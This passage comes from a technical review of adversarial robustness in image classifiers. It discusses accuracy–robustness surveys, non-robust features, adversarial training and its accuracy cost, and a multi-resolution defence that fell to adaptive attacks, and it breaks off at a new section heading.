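The choice of photographs probably did not produce the trend that Su and colleagues saw, because it persisted when they used only the 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly. However, they adjusted their L2 results for input size by dividing each L2 size by the number of pixels, and the L2 size of a given per-pixel change grows only with the square root of that number. The same per-pixel change would therefore score a third lower on a network with 336 by 336 pixel inputs than on one with 224 by 224. The L-infinity results do not have this problem.

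The attacks in the 2018 survey come closer to finding the smallest change that works, but the 2016 survey addressed the more relevant question, since an adversarial example only has to be misclassified.

### A survey of 283 networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 283 networks from about a decade of research. Of these, 127 were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the whole picture, and 123 were vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and computes how they relate to one another. Another 15 combined the two designs. (The other 18 are probably networks that the researchers trained themselves, 14 of them with a method described below and four with adversarial training.)

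The test images were 1,000 validation photographs, each from a different class. The attack was three-step PGD with an L2 budget, and a binary search estimated the smallest budget at which it worked. The search started with a range of 0.001 to 10 and tested the midpoint, keeping the lower half if the network made a mistake and the upper half otherwise. Ten rounds narrowed the range to a width of about 0.01. A network's score was the average L2 size of the changes the search found.

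The more accurate networks tended to need larger changes for an attack to succeed. The rank correlation between accuracy and size of change was 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, so the trend was strong but had plenty of exceptions. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer called EVA with 89.57% top-1 accuracy, needed changes about as large as adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks did, although its accuracy was about 22% higher. Vision transformers as a group needed larger changes than convolutional networks.

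The trend is the best support so far for the view that attacks weaken as accuracy rises. However, every attack succeeded on every image, so no network was immune. This alone does not show that small changes were enough, since the search could increase the allowed change until the network failed. Linsley and colleagues describe the image changes that fool newer networks as easier to detect, but they base this on the size of the changes and on example pictures, and did not test what people notice.

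### How reliable the trend is

Three steps are few for PGD, so the attack may stop well before it finds the smallest successful change. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* shows how large such errors can be. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy in all but one of 49 cases, by more than 10% in 13 and by more than 30% in eight. The networks tested had defences, which often make networks harder to attack properly.

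A weak attack would undermine the correlation between accuracy and robustness only if it overestimated robustness more for the more accurate networks. Overestimating every network's robustness by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. To check this, Linsley and colleagues ran a second attack, Carlini-Wagner, on 50 convolutional networks and 50 vision transformers, using 100 images. The smallest successful changes found by the two attacks had a rank correlation of 0.71 across networks.

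If accuracy has a correlation of 0.70 with the PGD results, and the PGD results have a correlation of 0.71 with the Carlini-Wagner results, accuracy's correlation with the Carlini-Wagner results could be anywhere from about 0 to about 1. The researchers report a similar pattern for both attacks, so a value near zero is unlikely, but it is consistent with these two correlations.

Input size is a more definite problem. Linsley and colleagues prepared the photographs in the way each network requires, so some networks received larger pictures than others. If every value changes by an amount c, the L2 sizes are:

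- 224 by 224 pixels: c × √150,528 ≈ 388c
- 336 by 336 pixels: c × √338,688 ≈ 582c

The same per-pixel change therefore counts as 1.5 times as large on the larger image. EVA takes 336-by-336-pixel images, so part of its high score comes from the unit of measurement. If the most accurate networks generally use larger inputs, the trend would look stronger than it is.

The L-infinity version of the survey is an important check because L-infinity size does not grow with the number of pixels. The main text gives a correlation of 0.72 between accuracy and the smallest L-infinity change, but the appendix gives the same number as the correlation between the L2 and L-infinity results, so one of the two descriptions is probably a mistake. A plot in the appendix shows the smallest L-infinity change rising with accuracy, so the upward trend is probably real, though its strength is uncertain.

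Even a strong correlation would not show that accuracy itself makes networks robust, because more accurate networks also tend to be larger and are often trained on more data or for longer. Longer training can by itself make a network more robust. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied delayed robustness, in which an undefended network starts to resist attacks long after its accuracy has stopped improving. They observed it in small networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

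They attribute the effect to a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. A network like this divides the space of images into regions and applies a linear rule within each, and the large values push the borders between regions away from the photographs. In a small vision transformer, 40% of the answers stayed the same under attack. Setting the four largest values to zero reduced this to 22%, while zeroing four random values left it at 39%. Zeroing the largest values also cut clean accuracy from 72% to 59%, so they matter for more than robustness. The attack budgets were also small, at 0.03 for digits compared with the usual 0.1 in the table from Yang and colleagues.

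### Where the changes fall in the picture

Linsley and colleagues also compared the attacks with ClickMe maps, in which people marked the areas of ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising objects. The maps tend to highlight animals' faces, the wheels and fronts of cars, and the wings and cockpits of aeroplanes. For each photograph, they calculated the rank correlation between the human map and the attack's changes. A high value means that the attack altered mostly the areas that people had marked.

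Attacks on more accurate networks tended to match the human maps less, with a rank correlation of −0.53. The average match was 0.38 for MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, and −0.15 for EVA, meaning that the attacks on EVA altered the marked areas slightly less than the rest of the image. In the example pictures, the attacks on EVA mainly changed the background.

Fooling the accurate networks thus tended to take large changes in places that people consider unimportant, while fooling the less accurate ones took small changes closer to the places people had marked. This trade-off counts against the idea that networks will eventually make only the mistakes that people make. Someone who looks at the monkey and ignores the background is unlikely to misidentify it when the background changes. But an attack that alters the monkey's face may not fool people either, because the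 maps show where people look for information, not what confuses them.

Linsley and colleagues tried to overcome the trade-off with the neural harmonizer, a training method that makes a network rely on the same parts of the picture as people do. During training, a program computes how strongly the network's answer depends on each pixel and compares this map with the human one. Leaving out some rescaling of the maps, training minimises

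L = L_class + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ(g) − Pᵢ(φ)‖₂ + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, g the network's map, φ the human map and θ the weights. Pᵢ shrinks a map to one of several sizes, so that the two have to agree in coarse outline as well as in detail. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of matching the human map and of keeping the weights small. Nearly 200,000 training photographs had human maps, and for the others the program used only the classification loss.

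The researchers trained 14 networks in this way. A harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but its average smallest change was lower, at 14.69 compared with 23.95. Both numbers exceed the paper's stated search limit of 10, so they are probably on a different scale and only their ratio is informative. Attacks on harmonized networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network.

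The training method partly explains the better match. PGD follows the network's gradient, which the harmonizer trains to resemble the human maps. Once a network has learned this, a gradient attack will focus on the marked areas even if the network is no closer to human vision in other ways. The increase in the smallest change needed to fool the network is more interesting, because the harmonizer does not train for it directly. However, the harmonized networks were only 69% to 79% accurate, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well at EVA's level of accuracy.

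### Visible alterations and the scale of training

A different kind of survey asks how networks cope with alterations that anyone can see. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose makers had trained them on anything from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of alteration:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
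- a half-transparent mask of circles over the picture
- half-transparent grids of other shapes, such as triangles and hexagons
- the object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- ImageNet-C, a set of 19 corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery, sketches and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects

None of the methods the paper calls attacks searches for a model's weak points. They apply much the same alterations to every model, with no limit on size. The results therefore measure how often a model fails on altered pictures in general, not the smallest alteration that would make it fail. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should test whether their trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

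They measured the attack success rate, the share of a model's correctly classified images that it gets wrong after the alteration, averaged over the six kinds. They fitted three formulas to the results.

| Formula based on | Change per tenfold training data | Change per tenfold model size |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | −3.16 points | |
| Model size only | | −13.39 points |
| Both together | −0.46 points | −12.53 points |

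Large models usually get more training data, so the data-only formula attributes some of the effect of model size to data. When the formula includes both, the effect of data nearly disappears. Data may still matter, because the 36 models also differ in design and data quality. The best of them, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images, fewer than 1% of the number used to train the largest models.

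Zimmerli and colleagues compared four models of the same design, CLIP-ViT-L-14, which removes design as a source of difference. These models learn from pictures paired with text. Increasing the training set from 400 million to 2.5 billion images from a similar source lowered the attack success rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. The other two models each learned from 2 billion images, drawn from different collections, and had rates of 24.0% and 18.5%. Changing the collection thus made about twice as much difference (5.5 percentage points) as the sixfold increase in the number of images (2.8 points).

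Clean accuracy predicted these results poorly. SigLIP2-SO400, a model trained on 22 billion images, scored 74.1% on unaltered ImageNet photographs, while an older vision transformer, ViT-L-16-384, scored 85.0%. Yet attacks using altered colours, both types of mask and replaced backgrounds succeeded more often against the older model.

The data-only formula can also give a rough sense of how slow the improvement is:

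success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of images)

The fitted line reaches zero at about 4 × 10¹⁷ images, or 18 million times as many as in the largest training set. This is not a reliable forecast, because the data cover a little over four powers of ten and the calculation goes more than seven powers beyond them. A straight line that fits rates between 10% and 50% also may not continue to zero.

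The answer also depends heavily on the formula. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the models trained on web images separately from the others, they got 7.7 × 10¹⁵ images for the web group and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for the rest. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula with both variables gives about 10⁵⁴ images. The formula based on model size alone reaches zero at 35 billion parameters, which would make the problem look almost solved.

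Zimmerli and colleagues also gave six people part of the test. The participants saw Imagenette photographs under a grid of hexagons and chose among ten classes with no time limit. They judged 25 photographs at each of four grid opacities, measured on a scale where 255 would hide the picture completely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Opacity | People (average) | DINOv2-B | ViT-B-16 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on masks |
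|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.72 | 99.90 | 99.85 |
| 64 | 97.33 | 99.26 | 98.24 | 89.32 | 99.13 |
| 96 | 96.00 | 95.82 | 90.04 | 52.05 | 97.43 |
| 128 | 93.33 | 86.52 | 59.49 | 26.17 | 87.16 |

In the paper's results, three models beat the human average at an opacity of 64, and the ResNet-50 trained on a similar mask beat it at 96, although the paper's text describes people as more robust than the models at every opacity. These leads are within the margin of error, since six people with 25 photographs each make only 150 judgements, and an average of 97.33% corresponds to four mistakes. At 128, people were about 6 percentage points ahead of the best model, with a sampling uncertainty of about 4 points either way.

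The ordinary ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy at that opacity, so high accuracy on unmasked images did not protect it. Some other models came much closer to human performance with this mask. These results don't measure resistance to optimised changes, because the same hexagons covered every picture.

### Accuracy under a fixed small budget

The smallest successful change can grow while robust accuracy at a fixed budget stays at zero. Suppose the smallest successful L-infinity change for every photograph rises from 0.5/255 to 1.5/255. This tripling would be clear progress towards changes that people notice, but an attacker with a budget of 4/255 would still succeed on every photograph. The trend that Linsley and colleagues found is therefore compatible with zero robust accuracy at 4/255.

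*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack, a strong attack, reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. Its main comparison uses a milder test because AutoAttack left these models' accuracies too low to tell them apart.

Under the formula from Su and colleagues, the smallest change that produces a chosen label averages an estimated 3.8/255 for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 2.8/255 for NASNet, the two most accurate networks in their survey. An attacker who accepts any wrong label never needs a larger change and usually needs a smaller one, so a budget of 4/255 would have been enough for most photographs on both networks. By contrast, eleven adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) kept between 38.8% and 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack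 at this budget.

Attacks with much smaller budgets also do considerable damage. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested four undefended networks on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of the benchmark, at a budget of 0.25. This is presumably an L2 budget, since the paper also uses budgets up to 3, which is too large a change for a single value between 0 and 1.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
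|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 41.36% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |

For comparison, a budget of 4/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows changes about 24 times as large in L2 size. The two most accurate networks differ by less than one point in clean accuracy but by 16 points under attack, and VGG-16 has the lowest accuracy under attack of the four. Four networks are too few to be evidence of a general trend, but these results show that a network's clean accuracy is a poor guide to its robustness.

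Some researchers consider AutoAttack's usual settings unrealistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that at a budget of 8/255, even a simple detector recognised nearly all of the altered images. A system that rejects suspicious images could therefore stop many of these attacks, although the classifier itself would be no more robust. People might still not notice the changes that a detector finds. The same paper found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, so AutoAttack results may overstate the robustness of recent networks with large inputs.

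Few studies have yet measured how recent large networks respond to small, optimised changes. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used three sizes of DINOv2, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters, to find defects in photographs of manufactured goods. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the smallest version performed best, contrary to the trend for larger models to be more robust. The paper suggests that the additional layers of a larger network amplify small changes to the input. In the survey by Zimmerli and colleagues, larger versions of DINOv2 coped better with visible alterations, such as a mask of hexagons. The two results are not directly comparable, because the defect-detection system included a defence and did not classify objects, but they leave open whether size also protects against optimised attacks.

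## Whether training can make a classifier both accurate and robust

Surveys of finished networks cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. Researchers can get closer to a cause by changing only the training. The best-known experiment of this kind suggests that training for accuracy alone will keep producing fragile networks, because an attacker can easily reverse some of the patterns that make a network accurate.

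### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

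E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is a robust feature if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has picked the worst allowed change δ for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the image can make the feature indicate the wrong label. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset contained a checkerboard pattern one brightness step above and below the normal values, and every dog photograph contained the reverse pattern. The pattern would predict the label perfectly and nobody would see it, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern.

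Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature. In the simplest version of the model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. Training then minimises

loss = −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)]

Each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. The checkerboard therefore affects the loss as much as ears or a tail do, if it predicts the label equally well.

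### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features could lead to correct answers. They built the CIFAR-10 version as follows.

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. Give each training image a new label. In one version the new label is random, and in the other it is always the next class on the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog".
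3. Run 100 steps of PGD on the image to make the trained network give the new label, within an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with its new label.
5. Train a fresh network on the stored pairs in the ordinary way.
6. Test the fresh network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of L2 size 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by about 2.3 brightness steps. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. A second experiment did the same with Restricted ImageNet, here with nine groups of animal classes and an L2 budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

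| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network that learned from the visible objects would do even worse with next-class labels, because it would call every dog in the test set a frog. The 43.7% accuracy must come from the alterations, so the patterns that PGD adds to make a classifier label a dog as a frog also help to recognise real photographs of frogs.

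The version with random labels is less conclusive. An attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature, and the new network may learn from that trace because the visible object no longer predicts the label. Gabriel Goh tested this possibility in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a collection of six comments on the paper. He found that this leakage explains a little of the random-label result and found no sign of it in the next-class result. Goh and another commenter, Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the next-class experiment with their own code.

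Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they recorded the values that an adversarially trained network produced in its last layer before the output. They then altered an unrelated image until it produced the same values, and gave it the training image's label. The new image should contain the features that the robust network uses, and any other features should be unrelated to the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network.

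| Training method and data (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

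Ordinary training can thus produce some robustness with suitable data, which is evidence against attributing fragility to the training procedure or the network's design alone. But the effect is limited to small budgets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. That budget allows changes of L2 size up to 1.74, more than three times the largest in the table. The paper also found that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, which would explain why the network remained fragile.

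The theory predicts that a network trained only for accuracy will keep using non-robust features as long as they help, and photographs evidently contain many that do. More accurate networks might even use more of them. But the experiments do not measure how much the best networks depend on these features, or how large a change an attacker needs to reverse them. The prediction is also only about what ordinary training tends to find. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which ordinary training finds a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

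### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

Some adversarial examples do not use predictive features at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to find flaws that belong to a single network. Besides the target network f, it uses ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. It alters the image to minimise

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

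where L is the loss and the average runs over the ten other networks. The left-hand term pushes the target network towards the wrong label, while the average keeps the other networks on the correct one. Nakkiran then trained new networks on the altered images with next-class labels, as in the earlier experiment. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
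| Success against the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's agreement with correct test labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's agreement with next-class test labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the target almost every time, but a new network learned nothing useful from the alterations. It learned from the visible objects instead and gave nearly every test image the wrong label. The results for ordinary PGD also qualify the original experiment, because the new network scored 23.7%, well above chance, but relied more on the visible objects than on the alterations. With an L2 attack, the network relied more on the alterations. It scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the next-class labels, which it would learn from the visible objects. The strength of the effect therefore depends on the attack.

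Nakkiran also constructed a task in which wrong training labels cause fragility. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule solves the task and resists very large changes to the images. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image, because fitting the wrong labels had bent its decision boundary close to the images. ImageNet may have a similar problem, given the label errors that Volkov and colleagues found.

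In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such flaws exist and said they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. They argued that fixing the flaws would not be enough, because attacks on the useful features would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations do not fool other networks, and that other networks learn nothing from them. This fits their explanation that transfer attacks work because separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features.

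The two kinds of weakness seem to matter at different attack budgets. Crawford and colleagues ran each altered image through four networks with the same design as the target but different random starts. If the networks' combined output changed about as much as it does between real images of the two classes, the researchers concluded that the attack had altered predictive features. If the output hardly changed, they attributed the attack's success to a flaw in the target network. On CIFAR-10, many successful attacks with small budgets exploited such flaws, while most attacks with larger budgets altered predictive features. Adversarially trained networks resisted the attacks that exploited flaws in individual networks, and an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to alter their predictive features substantially.

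They also flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images slightly. Images from ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those from an attack like Nakkiran's returned to the correct one. If more accurate networks have fewer individual flaws, the smallest change that fools them would grow with accuracy, as it did in the survey by Linsley and colleagues. It would stop growing once it was large enough to reverse the useful features, unless training also reduced the network's reliance on them.

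### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training discourages non-robust features by changing what the network minimises. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after an attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

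A feature that an attacker can reverse now raises the loss, however well it predicts the label on clean images. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it with PGD. One training iteration has these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images, for instance 128, with their labels.
2. Hold the weights still and run a fixed number of PGD steps on each image, to raise the loss as far as possible within the budget.
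3. Compute the loss on the altered images with the correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

When an image comes round again, the program attacks it afresh, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work.

Most of the computation goes to PGD's repeated gradients. Each gradient requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and ordinary training needs only one such pass per batch. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps, so each batch took eight passes and roughly eight times the computation. On ImageNet, researchers usually use fewer steps. The four networks that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used to generate its images were trained on three-step attacks at 4/255, which took about four times the ordinary computation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reduced computation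 further by training with one-step attacks, but used two steps for its largest network, which reached a robust accuracy of 47.60%.

Training with attacks that take little compute is risky because the network trains only on the perturbations those attacks find. If the attack is too weak, the network can learn to resist it without resisting stronger ones.

### What it has achieved

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy has risen by about 31 percentage points since adversarial training took its modern form. In late 2020, RobustBench listed an undefended network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The table compares it with four adversarially trained networks.

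| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on RobustBench, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The 73.71% comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used 500 million training samples. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so most of the samples came from an image generator and were mixed with real images at a ratio of seven to one. The paper also fitted formulas that predict the best combination of network size and amount of data for a given amount of computation. A network of 79 million parameters chosen with these formulas reached 71.59%, one point more than the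 previous record holder, which had 267 million. Another network trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%. The paper predicts by extrapolation that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%.

MeanSparse, the method behind the last row, modifies an already trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features around their average values. It also holds the highest ImageNet score on RobustBench. Applied to Swin-L, a large vision transformer, it gives 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. For comparison, AlexNet's clean accuracy was 56.9%.

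Undefended networks score close to zero at these budgets, so this is a large improvement. But an attacker can still make the best of the defended networks fail on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and well over a third of ImageNet photographs, with changes that are hard to see.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, so they don't show how much accuracy the networks lose by being made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of the best ordinary network on the same benchmark and of an ordinary network with the same or a similar design. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

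| Benchmark and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched design | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 | −17.88 |

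(Some captions in the paper give different ranges, which its tables contradict.)

The matched comparison is the better measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have newer designs and more training data. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design for all 30 models. Across all the benchmarks, including ImageNet, he had to use a similar design for about half of the models. For many ordinary ImageNet networks, he also used the accuracies reached with their original training recipes. Improved recipes exist, so the gap of 8.5 points may be too small.

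The best ordinary network on ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 91.0%, or 9 errors per 100 photographs. The average robust network makes 27 errors and the most robust one makes 21. By this comparison, protection against attacks comes with two or three times as many errors on ordinary photographs. The gap is smaller when robust networks are compared with ordinary networks of matching design, and one of the 30 ImageNet models was even 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

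The gap varies too much to be a fixed law. It is smallest for the weakest attack, the L2 budget of 0.5, and largest on CIFAR-100, which has many classes and only 500 training images for each. It has also shrunk over time. In 2019, the robust ImageNet networks averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, 25 points below that year's best ordinary network. In 2024, they averaged 77.35%, less than 14 points below that year's best.

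Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on an artificial dataset, and Yang and colleagues replied that real image classes are far enough apart to avoid it. A shrinking gap suggests that part of the accuracy loss comes from the methods and data used at the time. It does not show that the loss will disappear, and newer methods still lose some accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen networks during adversarial training, reports a modest loss of clean accuracy, and describes this as a common trade-off.

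The robust models in VanillaBench all date from 2024 or earlier, because RobustBench has no later entries. VanillaBench's figures may therefore overstate how much accuracy classifiers now lose when they are trained to be robust.

### Whether more data lowers the price

Adversarial training seems to need more data than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this is because a network that must ignore non-robust features has less information to learn from in each image.

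The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Between 2017 and 2024, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% to 73.71%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68%. If the two were simply in competition, improving one should have lowered the other. The later networks were also larger and used better training methods, so data does not explain the whole improvement. But the network trained only on synthetic images reached a clean accuracy of 93.27%, about 2 points below ordinary networks of similar design trained on real images.

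The largest test of the idea on ImageNet is *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) by Wang, Li and colleagues. They trained vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.4 billion captioned web images. To save compute, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, and used larger images and stronger attacks only in a shorter final stage. Their largest network, a ViT-g, reached a clean accuracy of about 84% and a robust accuracy of about 71% at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record for robust accuracy.

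Both figures are higher than those of the Swin-L network with MeanSparse, by about 9 points and 5 points. The gap to the best ordinary network narrows from about 12 points to about 7. More data and a larger network together can evidently reduce the accuracy lost by training against attacks, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed. It also does not measure that loss for this network, which would require training the same transformer on the same images without attacks. Even with more than a billion training images, the network could be made to get about 29% of the test photographs wrong under attack, compared with about 16% without one.

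### A defence that did not survive re-evaluation

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) sought robustness without relying on adversarial training. It was inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so receives slightly different views of a scene. The classifier receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It also makes predictions from its intermediate layers and combines them with a voting rule that limits the influence of any single layer. This design was meant to force an attacker to fool many layers at many resolutions with the same perturbation.

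They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was close to the record for that dataset, and the CIFAR-100 figure was above the previous record. Attacks on the classifier also produced perturbations that looked like the target class to people, as one would expect if it relied on the same features as human vision.

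In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) re-evaluated the defence with attacks adapted to it. Its robust accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, at the same budget of 8/255. Standard attacks had missed many adversarial examples because the defence made the gradient a poor guide. Its random noise changes the gradient from one run to the next, and its voting rule ignores most of the votes, so the gradient does not show how a small change to the image would affect them. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many runs and attack a smoother version of the voting rule.

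The same thing had happened to many earlier defences. The 2020 ranking on RobustBench includes four published methods with clean accuracies between 89.16% and 93.79% but robust accuracies below 1.5% under AutoAttack. The multi-resolution defence shows that AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench says that attacks designed for a particular defence are valuable but take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, so it restricts the kinds of model it accepts. For an unusual defence, a high AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried an attack designed for that defence. Adversarially trained networks have a better record. The 2017 network still classified 44.04% of images correctly under AutoAttack three years later.

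Even the standard test, AutoAttack, is slow for large networks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* that it took 5.4 hours on a powerful processor to test the Swin-L network with MeanSparse on 1,000 images, or about 19 seconds per image. They propose a much faster check that needs no attack and instead computes one gradient per image to measure how well the areas where the network is most sensitive match the edges in the picture. On average, this check ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did.

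Wang and colleagues' measure could be useful for sorting many models quickly, but it would be risky to treat it as proof of robustness. The multi-resolution defence also had gradients that looked meaningful to people, but was still easy to break. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a first stage before tests with real attacks, and do not claim that it guarantees robustness.

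## Photographs taken outside the benchmark

Adversarial attacks search for the image near a photograph that a classifier handles worst. A much milder test is to take new photographs of the same kinds of object and check whether the classifier still recognises them. A difference between training and test photographs that nobody designed as an attack is called a natural distribution shift. If a network matches people on ImageNet but falls behind them after such a shift, it has reached human-level accuracy only on ImageNet. Its adversarial examples are then weaker evidence about whether a classifier that saw as well as people do would have them too.

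### A second ImageNet test

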